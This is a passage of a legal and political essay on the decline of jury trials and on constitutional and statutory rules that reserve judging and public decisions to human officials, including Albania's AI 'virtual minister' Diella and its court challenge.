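About 15% of federal criminal cases ended in a trial in 1962 and under 5% in 2002, according to Marc Galanter's *The Vanishing Trial* (2004). John Gramlich's analysis for the Pew Research Center, *Fewer than 1% of federal criminal defendants were acquitted in 2022* (2023), covers 71,954 defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2022. Of these, 89.5% pleaded guilty, and courts dismissed the charges against another 8.2%. Only 1,669 defendants, or 2.3%, went to trial, and a few of those trials were before a judge alone.

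Most of the pleas come from bargains in which the prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence to a defendant who gives up her trial. Suppose she faces ten years if a jury convicts her and thinks the chance of that is 50%. Her expected sentence at trial is five years, so an offer of three is attractive. An innocent defendant who puts the chance at 35% has the same reason to accept, since her expected sentence is three and a half years. If the prosecutor can add a charge that doubles the sentence to 20 years, the three-year offer is attractive to anyone who thinks the chance of conviction is above 15%.

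Kentucky accused Paul Hayes of passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty, and threatened otherwise to charge him under a repeat-offender law that carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, the prosecutor brought the charge, and a jury convicted him. He was sentenced to life in prison. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the threat did not violate the Constitution.

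Defendants who insist on a trial help the others, because trials are expensive and limit how hard prosecutors can press. If one in ten of the defendants in 2022 had refused to plead guilty, the federal courts would have faced about 7,200 trials, more than four times as many as they held. Prosecutors would have had to drop weak cases or improve their offers. But nobody can expect a woman facing 20 years in prison to risk that sentence for strangers, so each defendant pleads guilty, just as each member of the co-op delegates. The co-op's members were under no threat, however, whereas the state threatens defendants with longer sentences if they refuse.

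The rest of the community also loses something when few cases reach a jury. Jurors sometimes refuse to convict under a law they think too harsh, and prosecutors who seldom face juries have little chance to learn of such objections. Alexis de Tocqueville, whom the Court quoted in *Powers*, did not know whether juries were useful to litigants, but was certain that they benefited the people who served. The federal criminal trials of 2022 would have needed about 20,000 jurors, or roughly one American adult in 13,000. State courts hold far more jury trials, but most of their convictions also come from pleas.

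### England's plan

England and Wales have no text like Article III, so Parliament can cut back jury trials by passing an ordinary law. The pressure to do so comes from the backlog in the Crown Court, where juries sit, which had reached almost 80,000 cases by late 2025. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, proposed in his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) that a judge and two magistrates should try mid-level offences, roughly those likely to bring three years in prison or less. Most magistrates are unpaid volunteers without a law degree.

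In December 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, announced a more drastic version in which the judge would sit alone. Defendants would also lose their right to insist on a jury in cases that either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can hear. Juries would still try murder, rape and other grave crimes. In February 2026 the government introduced the Courts and Tribunals Bill to enact the plan.

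Delay is a serious reason to limit jury trials, because if a victim waits four years and then gives up, the community hasn't judged anything. But Leveson's version would have kept two lay magistrates, so saving time did not require removing every lay person. The government presumably dropped the magistrates because there are too few of them, which is an argument for recruiting more.

A community right would have been useful to cite against this plan, because the loss falls on people other than defendants. But in Britain only Parliament has the authority to speak for the whole community, and it was being asked to make the change. The residents of the imaginary town had the same problem with their council.

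### Judges who could be judged

None of this explains why those who judge should be human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that whoever judges should be liable to be judged in turn. Such a person approaches the defendant with the thought "there but for the grace of God", and her verdict is then part of a people's self-government. They take the criminal jury as the clearest case. They admit that role-reversibility was not, in any strong sense, why juries arose, but they think it explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it.

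Role-reversibility also fills a gap in the case for juries. Human judgment requires someone who can be held accountable for the decision, but jurors are accountable to almost nobody. They usually give no reasons, and English judges have been unable to punish them for a verdict since *Bushel's Case* (1670), which arose when a court fined jurors for acquitting two Quaker preachers. They do, however, share in the consequences of their decisions, because they live under the law they apply and could face a jury themselves.

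An AI system fails this test today because no court can try it or send it to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. But adding AI to the criminal code wouldn't be enough. A model would have nothing to fear from a trial if its owner could restore a copy after a court ordered it deleted, or if it had no stake in its own survival.

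Human judges can also struggle to pass the test if it is applied strictly. A well-paid judge could in theory be tried for stealing food, but she has little reason to steal any. If formal liability is enough, a legislature could make machines liable with a single clause. If the test instead requires a judge to be able to imagine herself in the defendant's place, many human judges do badly. A jury does better because random selection brings in people who have been poor or have had trouble with the police. But many American states bar people with felony convictions from juries, which removes the people who know best what it is like to be a defendant.

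Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be to stop people from imposing on others burdens they would never accept themselves. If voters write the criminal law and an AI system applies it equally to everybody, including the voters and the system's makers, then everyone who helped make the law is still subject to it. This reply seems good for an ordinary theft charge. It is weaker where the law leaves a question open, such as whether a frightened man used reasonable force, because the system then makes part of the law without being subject to it.

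Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. An experiment in *Judge AI* (2025) bears on the practical side of this. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the ruling under appeal. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done the opposite. Prompts urging the model to behave more like a human judge did not change this.

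A developer could train a machine to be lenient, so that result doesn't show that machines can't be merciful. It also doesn't clearly favour the judges, because sympathy had no legal bearing on the appeal and people like Rosa, in the automated town, tend to get less of it. Defenders of mercy have to accept that a judge who is free to spare people may spare only those who remind her of herself.

Role-reversibility supports human judges more directly than it supports juries, since even the last human judge in an automated court system would satisfy it.

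### Three chatbots as jurors

In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school staged the trial of a fictional teenager, Henry Justus, on a robbery charge. Three AI models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, served as the jury. They received a running transcript of the testimony and then deliberated in front of the audience. A single invented case can't show how accurate AI juries are, and the organisers mainly wanted people to discuss whether such a jury could be accurate, unbiased and legitimate.

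Unlike human jurors, the three models in this design could read a witness's words but not watch the witness hesitate. This may matter little, because people are poor at detecting lies from demeanour and later models can process video. The small number of models is a more lasting problem. The federal trials of 2022 would have drawn on some 20,000 people, so one juror's prejudice affected one verdict. If the same three models sat in every trial, a shared prejudice would affect every verdict, and there would be no other jury to reach a different result. Running a hundred copies with different instructions would vary the arguments, but the supplier would still have chosen the whole panel.

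Models could be more useful in helping jurors deliberate, for instance by finding a passage in six weeks of testimony. They would still have to persuade each other, and that persuasion makes the jury's work a participatory good.

### Juries that err, and countries without them

Juries make mistakes, but it is hard to say how many because there is no independent record of who was guilty. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in roughly three-quarters of the trials, and where they differed the jury was usually more lenient, but this doesn't show who was right. Nor would an AI system's agreeing with judges 95% of the time show that it was better than a jury, because juries exist partly to disagree with officials.

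Discrimination is a stronger objection. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied felony trials in two Florida counties. When the pool of potential jurors was entirely white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the pool included even one Black person. In England, Lammy's own 2017 review of the justice system found that juries convicted defendants at similar rates whatever their ethnicity. So the bias seems to depend heavily on who serves, which makes *Powers* more valuable. O'Connor pointed out in *Blakely* that judges' sentences in Washington also varied with race too often when judges could sentence as they liked, and that the gap narrowed substantially after the state gave them guidelines.

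Many democracies do not use juries. The Netherlands leaves criminal trials to professional judges. Germany replaced its juries in 1924 with panels on which lay people and judges decide together, and Japan began using mixed panels for serious crimes in 2009. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a fair trial doesn't require a jury. The Dutch clearly govern themselves without juries, so a right to a jury is not one that every people must have. It is more plausibly one people's chosen way of securing a general interest in taking part in punishment, which mixed panels can also serve. Where a people has chosen juries, officials who let them fall out of use undo that choice without consulting the people.

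The most direct objection is that the right belongs only to the defendant, which is nearly correct as a statement of current American law. The objection also has moral force. The defendant is the one who goes to prison, and forcing her to face a jury she expects to be prejudiced, for the sake of her neighbours' civic education, would use her as a means to their ends. The Court in *Singer* left open whether a defendant with a compelling reason of this kind might be entitled to trial by a judge alone.

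The community can have a right to judge without forcing anyone to trial. Appleman (2010), in *The Plea Jury*, suggests that a panel of lay citizens should hear the defendant admit her crime and then decide whether the plea and the sentence are acceptable. The defendant keeps her bargain if it is fair, and the community gets a say in the nine cases out of ten it now never sees. If a panel of twelve could hear six pleas a day, the roughly 64,400 federal pleas of 2022 would have taken about 129,000 days of jurors' time. That year's trials took about 100,000 days, assuming an average of five days per trial, so plea juries would have slightly more than doubled the total.

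The scheme is weak because both lawyers would urge the panel to approve the plea. With an hour for each case and nobody to argue the other side, plea jurors might soon agree to everything. Instead, a panel could hear one plea in ten and spend most of a day on it, with a lawyer paid to question the bargain. That would cost about the same, and prosecutors would not know in advance which of their offers twelve jurors would examine.

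## Constitutions that reserve public power to human officials

Ministers, judges and civil servants make most of a state's decisions, under constitutional rules largely written before computers existed. These rules can keep decisions with people without mentioning AI. A constitution can set requirements for office that software can't meet, such as taking an oath or the US Constitution's minimum age of 35 for a president. It can make officials accountable, for instance by letting parliament dismiss a minister, a penalty that would punish nobody if software held the office. It can also limit who may delegate a power, and to whom.

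Rules that reserve public power to officials also exclude most humans. An accountant with no post in the tax office cannot legally issue a tax demand, however well she could calculate it. Such rules may therefore protect human judgment only by accident, or may guarantee only that a human signs a machine's decision.

### Germany, from the voters to the official

Under Article 20 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it in elections and through legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The Federal Constitutional Court has developed this into the idea of a chain in which voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and the ministers direct the officials. A citizen who receives a tax demand can therefore trace the authority of the official who sent it back to an election.

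An official also acts for the people by following the statutes and the minister's instructions. The Court considers these constraints together with her appointment, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other. A program isn't appointed, but it might follow a statute more exactly than any official would. Article 20 therefore supports a strong argument against a machine that makes policy and a much weaker one against a machine that issues parking fines.

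Article 33(4) of Germany's Basic Law requires that, "as a rule", public servants who owe the state a special duty of loyalty exercise its sovereign powers on a regular basis. Courts have enforced this principle even in small matters. In January 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt threw out a €15 parking fine because the city had used a private company's worker, dressed in an official-looking uniform, to record the offence. But "as a rule" allows exceptions. In 2012 the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint of a man whom a company's employees had locked in his room at a secure psychiatric hospital in Hesse. The court found that the state had good reasons for the exception and that public bodies still controlled the company. Both cases concerned who was acting for the state, so even a civil servant who decided carelessly would have met the requirement.

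Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges. In 1967 the Constitutional Court relied on it to stop tax offices from imposing criminal fines. Both the tax officials and the judges were human, so the ruling did not address decisions by machines. German courts nevertheless use computers to issue millions of payment orders for unpaid debts, and under the code of civil procedure these orders can carry the court's seal instead of a signature. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to a judge.

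The rule that comes closest to protecting judgment itself is in an ordinary statute, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act. Section 35a, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Under such a rule, the imaginary town's system could calculate the fee for a building permit but could not decide how much shade is too much. Another section lets authorities issue machine-made decisions without anyone's signature or name.

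Section 35a has two gaps. It covers only decisions that a machine makes entirely, so it does not apply when an official spends five minutes approving an AI recommendation. It also does not govern tax or social benefits, which have their own, looser rules. The social code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case, so decisions in the town's benefits office would probably be less protected than those in its planning department.

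### Voters who defended their parliament

The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 gave the European Union more power over its member states. The German parliament approved it by 515 votes to 58, but several people, including the conservative MP Peter Gauweiler, complained to the Constitutional Court. To challenge a law there, a German normally has to show that it affects her own rights. The complainants relied on Article 38, which governs elections to parliament, and argued that the right to vote means little if parliament has nothing left to decide. The Court had accepted this idea in principle in 1993, in a case about an earlier EU treaty.

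In its Lisbon judgment of June 2009, the Court accepted the treaty but found that an accompanying German law breached voters' rights because it gave parliament too little say over how the EU's new powers would grow. Parliament had to pass a better law before Germany could ratify. The judges also listed areas in which a people must keep enough room to decide for itself: criminal law, the use of police and military force, taxes and spending, social policy, and culturally sensitive subjects such as schools, family law and religion.

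The judgment concerned transferring those powers to people in Brussels, but its reasoning could also apply to machines. In 2011, in a case about loans to Greece, the Court held that parliament may not agree to an unlimited payment mechanism that, once started, runs automatically and outside parliament's control. A law that let an AI system set the federal budget, with parliament unable to amend it, looks like such a mechanism. But if members could overrule the system on any item, a voter would have little ground for complaint even if they approved every item unread, because the judgment protects parliament's power to decide and does not require members to use it carefully.

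Article 79(3) protects the principles of Article 20 from amendment by any majority. The Basic Law's drafters remembered that in 1933 more than two-thirds of the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. An amendment that replaced parliament with an AI system would almost certainly be void. One that let machines decide planning cases might well be valid, since Article 79(3) does not list Article 33(4). The Lisbon judges left open the question raised by the imaginary referendum, whether the limit also binds a people that adopts an entirely new constitution.

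### Rules that people write in Finland, France and Italy

Finland has no constitutional court and no unamendable clause. Its 1999 constitution relies more on holding officials accountable. Section 118 makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone harmed by an unlawful act may request that the civil servant be punished. Section 124 lets the state delegate administrative tasks outside the public authorities only under an Act of parliament, and never if the task involves a significant exercise of public power.

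Automation made it hard to tell who was responsible for a decision. The Constitutional Law Committee, whose MPs check bills against the constitution, examined plans for automated immigration decisions in 2018 and 2019 and called for general legislation. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax office's automated decisions, partly because it was unclear which official was responsible for a decision that no official had seen.

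Parliament passed general rules in 2023. An authority may now decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, based on the law, so a system that learns its own rules from past files can't make the decisions. Anyone who is refused something must be able to request a free review decided by a person. In the town, an officer could judge the shade and leave the rest of the permit to the system. These rules protect human judgment about as well as workable rules can, though no rule can ensure that the officer looks carefully at the garden.

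In decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, considered a challenge by a group of senators to a law that let authorities base some individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The senators argued that officials would be giving up their rule-making power to programs that write their own rules. The Council upheld the law because it allowed only algorithms whose rules and criteria officials had set in advance. Officials must also be able to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

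This limit addresses one of the town's complaints better than section 35a does. Under the French decision, officials would have to check and approve any change that a supplier's software update made to the planning rules. But the decision does not expressly reserve discretionary cases for officials. They can exercise their judgment once, when they set the criteria, and look at an individual case only if someone appeals. They may not rely on the algorithm alone when they reply to an appeal.

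Italy's courts reached a similar position before its legislature did. In 2019 rulings on teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to jobs far from home, the highest administrative court held that people must be able to learn the rule behind such a decision and that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject it. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025 limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and makes the human decision-maker solely responsible.

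Article 15 of the same law, on the courts, is stricter. When courts use AI, it always reserves to the judge every decision on the meaning and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. Because this covers the steps of judging as well as the final ruling, a judge who signed a machine's assessment of the witnesses would be breaking the law. A breach would be hard to detect, because Article 15 does not require judges to disclose which AI systems they use, although Article 13 requires this of lawyers. A litigant would have to infer the breach from the written reasons, which the constitution requires judges to give but which a machine can draft.

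### Officers and contractors in the United States

Under the US Constitution, the president appoints the main "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser ones. The Supreme Court said in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. If Congress gave an AI system the final word on benefits appeals, a person who lost could object that nobody had appointed the system. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an investment adviser won a new hearing because the agency's staff, rather than its commissioners, had chosen the judge who heard his case. He did not have to show that the judge had decided it badly.

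A constitution can give the final say to a properly appointed official without requiring that official to consider each decision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Patent Office judges who settle patent disputes could not have the final say because they were not appointed as principal officers. Its remedy was to let the office's Senate-confirmed director review their rulings, but the director does not have to read any of them.

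The Court did require judgment in an older case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which concerned fees at the Kansas City stockyards. It held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants may sift the evidence, but the official has to consider it herself. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the agriculture secretary about how he had reached his decision. An official must therefore think about an AI system's ruling before adopting it, but people who challenge the decision will usually be unable to question her about whether she did.

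The Court has also limited delegation to private parties. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) upheld a subsidy scheme in which a private company estimates how much telephone carriers must pay, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission decides. Yet under the commission's rules, the charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. If an AI system did the company's work, it could in effect set the charge for years without anyone at the commission reviewing the figures, and the scheme might still pass the Court's test.

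The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 comes closer to protecting human judgment. It defines a class of work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it, including work that requires discretion in applying federal authority or value judgments in making the government's decisions. Federal procurement rules have long listed awarding contracts as an example. But the Act concerns outsourcing to companies, so an agency whose own staff run an AI system can argue that it has kept the work in-house.

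Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must speak very clearly to delegate a question of major importance. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes similar limits for AI. He thinks people should design the rules on especially grave matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely instruct and oversee the AI that does. Where the work is technical, he would let AI do the research and propose an answer for an accountable human to accept or reject. He also wants AI systems to give reasons for their decisions, as American agencies must, which would help the human reject bad proposals but would not give her more time to read them.

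### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet with a member "virtually created by artificial intelligence". The system, called Diella (Albanian for "sun"), was to take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", the newspaper Dawn reported. It had begun in January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to a government page quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, and 36,000 documents bore its digital seal.

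The legal texts did not go as far as the announcement. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama and made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The decree of 15 September that appointed the cabinet repeated that responsibility. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time in the parliamentary debate on the new government, saying that the decree had made it one of his responsibilities. In the video that followed, the avatar said it had not come to replace people. The opposition objected that Diella was neither human nor an Albanian citizen. The government won the vote with 82 of the 140 seats, according to Dnews' *Αλβανία*.

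Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages on Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. They also claimed a breach of the rules for appointing ministers.

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November. It did not decide whether the decrees were constitutional. Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case the court may hear, and the majority examined three of them:

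- The court can review general rules. The disputed passages addressed one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create any powers or structures, so the majority did not count them as general rules.
- It can settle disputes over powers between institutions. The president may have intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet or parliament, but one-fifth of the deputies could not complain of this because they had not identified any power of their own that he had infringed.
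- It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. The majority found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet, so there was no officeholder to check.

*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the rules on eligibility do not apply to the virtual minister because it is a program without legal capacity. The deputies had complained that it could not meet those rules. The odd result seems to be that a decree calling something a minister is harder to challenge when that thing is more obviously unfit to be one.

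The court did set limits on AI in general. It wrote in its notice, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), that a technological tool "cannot create, extend, transfer or replace" public powers. According to Radio Nacional (2026), which gives the fullest account of the conditions in the final decision, authorities need a clear and foreseeable legal basis, especially when a system's results may affect citizens' rights. They must also provide human oversight, guard against algorithmic bias, and be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. The body or official to whom the law gave the power always remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

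One judge agreed with the result but thought the court needed only to find that the decrees contained no general rule. In this judge's view, the majority should not have carried out kinds of review that the deputies had never requested, and doing so might block later challenges on those grounds.

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises their opinion that the court should have ruled on the merits, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They rejected the view that presenting Diella as a minister was just a political choice or a matter of image, and they would have annulled the passages. Their dissent is the clearest judicial statement so far that a constitution can reserve an office for human beings without saying so. But Rama had already taken responsibility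 for Diella by decree, so they would also have to argue that a minister must make the decisions he answers for.

The difference between Rama and Diella matters when something goes wrong. A special court for corruption and organised crime had suspended the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku. In February 2026 the government's attempt to undo the suspension failed when the Constitutional Court split four to four. Java News' *Kërkesa për pezullim/ Kushtetuesja del barazim për Ballukun, rrëzohet kërkesa e qeverisë* (2026) prints the notice of that ruling, which says that ministers are subject to the law and can be held responsible for breaking it. The government can switch Diella off, but no court can hold Diella responsible in that way.

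The court's limits would still allow contracts to be awarded with little judgment by anyone. An official could sign each award based on the system's ranking, under a procedure that provides for oversight, and still hold both the power and the responsibility. Much depends on what the legislature adds. In December 2025 two Albanian organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the existing rules on AI in administration offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties or oversight mechanism. Albania's Council of Ministers has since drafted a law, *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale*, modelled on the EU's AI Act, and put it out for consultation.

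ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that the appointment remains in force, although in the majority's view no appointment was ever made.

Rama has a point that officials who can be held responsible can still take bribes, and a system that ranks bids by published criteria might be less corrupt. But whoever sets the criteria or controls the software faces the same temptation, and a single change could affect every tender. Publishing every bid and score, and requiring an official to explain any departure from the ranking, would achieve much of what Rama promised without a virtual minister.

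### A proposal to reserve tasks for humans

Older constitutions had no reason to expressly reserve judging for humans, since nothing else could do it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) define AI systems as models that carry out functions "previously reserved for thinking, judging, and reasoning human beings". They wrote the guide for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which was then considering a treaty on AI.

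Some participants wanted that treaty to restore the reservation by law. The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021) records a draft under which certain tasks "may need to be reserved for humans rather than machines" because of their possible effect on human dignity. Estonia's representative said the paragraph did not consist of legal provisions. Russia's representative wanted a clearer text limited to respect for dignity, with the reasoning moved to an explanatory report. The minutes also record a call for caution about creating new rights where interpreting existing ones might be enough. The group ALLAI replied that existing rights have gaps, and proposed a right to human autonomy, agency and oversight over AI with a large impact.

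The objection about drafting was fair, because "may need to be reserved" places no duty on anyone and the draft named no tasks. Dignity was also not an obvious reason to reserve a town's planning policy for humans, since nobody is humiliated if a machine sets it. The treaty that followed, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024, obliges states to see that AI does not undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges, but it does not reserve any task for humans.

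### Changing the rules and enforcing them

The rules differ a great deal in how easily a government can get rid of them and in who can complain of a breach.

| Rule | How to change it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, principles of Article 20 | No amendment may affect them | Any voter, if parliament gives away too much power |
| Germany, Articles 33(4) and 92 | Two-thirds of both chambers | A person whom an official act affects |
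| Germany, section 35a | Ordinary law | A person who receives the decision |
| Finland, sections 118 and 124 | Two-thirds of parliament, normally after an election | The Constitutional Law Committee, before a bill passes; anyone, by complaint to the ombudsman |
| Finland, rules of 2023 | Ordinary law, within the constitution | A person who receives the decision; anyone, by complaint to the ombudsman |
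| France, limits of 2018 | Constitutional amendment | Sixty deputies or senators, before a law takes effect; litigants afterwards |
| Italy, Law 132 | Ordinary law | A party to the case |
| US rules on appointments | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | A person whom the officer's decision harms |
| Albania, rules on ministers | Two-thirds of parliament | Unclear since the Diella ruling |

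The rules that protect judgment most directly are the easiest to repeal. A bare majority could repeal Germany's section 35a or Italy's Article 15, though a German or Italian court might still find some of their content in the constitution. The rules that are hardest to change mostly concern appointment, responsibility and the powers of parliament. The French limits are an exception, because they have constitutional force and protect officials' control over the criteria, which is something close to judgment.

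Rama's party won 83 seats in Albania's parliament, the newspaper Okaz reports, but a constitutional amendment needs 93, so he can't rewrite the rules on ministers without votes from outside his party. His party can still pass ordinary laws that give AI systems more work while leaving an official's name on the result, and the court's decision suggests that this would satisfy the constitution.

Enforcement is the weaker point. Albania's Constitutional Court hears groups of deputies when they claim to defend a power of their own. The heading of its *Vendim nr. 62* (2026) shows that in May 2026 it examined a dispute over powers that 38 deputies, at least a quarter of parliament, had brought against parliament itself. With Diella, however, the deputies were defending everybody's interest in having human ministers. A company that loses a tender could presumably challenge that one award, but the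 winning company has no reason to, and a taxpayer has no award to challenge.

American courts are just as strict. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), an association of military reservists objected that members of Congress held commissions in the reserves, although the Constitution bars them from other federal offices. The Supreme Court refused to rule on the objection because all citizens shared the reservists' interest and none of the reservists had suffered an individual injury. It added that the possibility that nobody could sue "is not a reason to find standing". Raz's account bases collective rights on this kind of shared interest, but American courts dismiss cases that rest on it alone.

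The German approach has drawbacks. If any voter can bring a complaint about parliament's powers, one professor can delay a treaty that nearly everyone supports, and unelected judges decide the matter. Finland's ombudsman avoids most of these problems. Anyone can complain, whether or not the decision affected them, but the ombudsman mainly criticises and recommends. This was enough in the tax office case because parliament was willing to legislate. A government determined to keep its system could do so despite the criticism.

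### A right of the people or a rule about offices

Most of these rules are structural. They divide power among offices, and a person can invoke them only when an office without authority has done something to her. The driver in Frankfurt got his €15 back, but the city's residents had no claim of their own. The US Supreme Court explained in *Bond v. United States* (2011) that structural principles also "protect the individual", so people may rely on them in their own cases. Structural rules have an advantage over an individual right such as Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court held in *CFTC v. Schor* (1986) that parties can't cure a defect by consenting to it when the division of powers itself is at stake. On that reasoning, a litigant's consent could not make an AI judge lawful, though the Court has since let parties consent to final rulings by bankruptcy judges, who lack the usual life tenure.

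Article 15 of France's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen* (1789), which is still part of its constitutional law, explicitly gives "society" the right to require every public official to account for his administration. In 2020 the national students' union relied on it to challenge the secrecy of the algorithms that universities use to sort applicants. The Constitutional Council held that the article guarantees access to administrative documents, and that each university must publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used algorithms. Although the union had invoked a right of society, the Council treated it as a guarantee of access that individuals can use. An official can also meet the duty to account for a decision without having weighed it.

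The Lisbon complaint comes closest to a collective right. Each voter brings it in her own name but defends a power that all voters share. It also avoids Jones's worry about giving one person a right over her compatriots' lives, because a voter who wins gets no more say than anyone else and only ensures that everyone's vote still counts for something. The Court based the claim on each person's dignity and her individual right to vote, so in law it is an individual right to a shared good. On the interest theory, one could instead describe it as a right that the people hold jointly and that any of them may enforce.

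The choice theory points to a different holder, because it gives the right to whoever can release the German state from its duty under Article 20. Neither a voter nor parliament can do that. If anyone can, it is the people as a whole, by adopting a new constitution. But the people as a whole can't go to court, so only single voters and certain institutions could enforce a right that belonged to the people. That would be an awkward kind of group right. It is simpler to call the duty a structural rule with an unusually broad right to complain.

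None of these rules gives a people a group right to human judgment. The Lisbon complaint protects a parliament's power to decide, section 35a protects human judgment but gives no group a right to it, and the Albanian decision mainly protects the link between a power and an official who answers for it.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, propose something closer to a true group right. They argue that using algorithms to allocate benefits or housing is an exercise of public power, so the people governed must authorise it through their own institutions. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, they would let tribal governments, tenants' councils and other local bodies approve or refuse algorithmic tools within their own areas, and let local governments decline federal money tied to such tools. An individual could resist a system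 that intrudes on conscience by showing a credible threat of interference, without proving actual harm.

This would give a named group a power it could defend in court, which the Albanian deputies lacked. A tenants' council is also more likely than a national parliament to know how a letting algorithm affects tenants. But a group that can refuse can also accept, and the proposal would need a rule about who speaks for each group. In the imaginary town, that would presumably be the council, which has already signed the contract.
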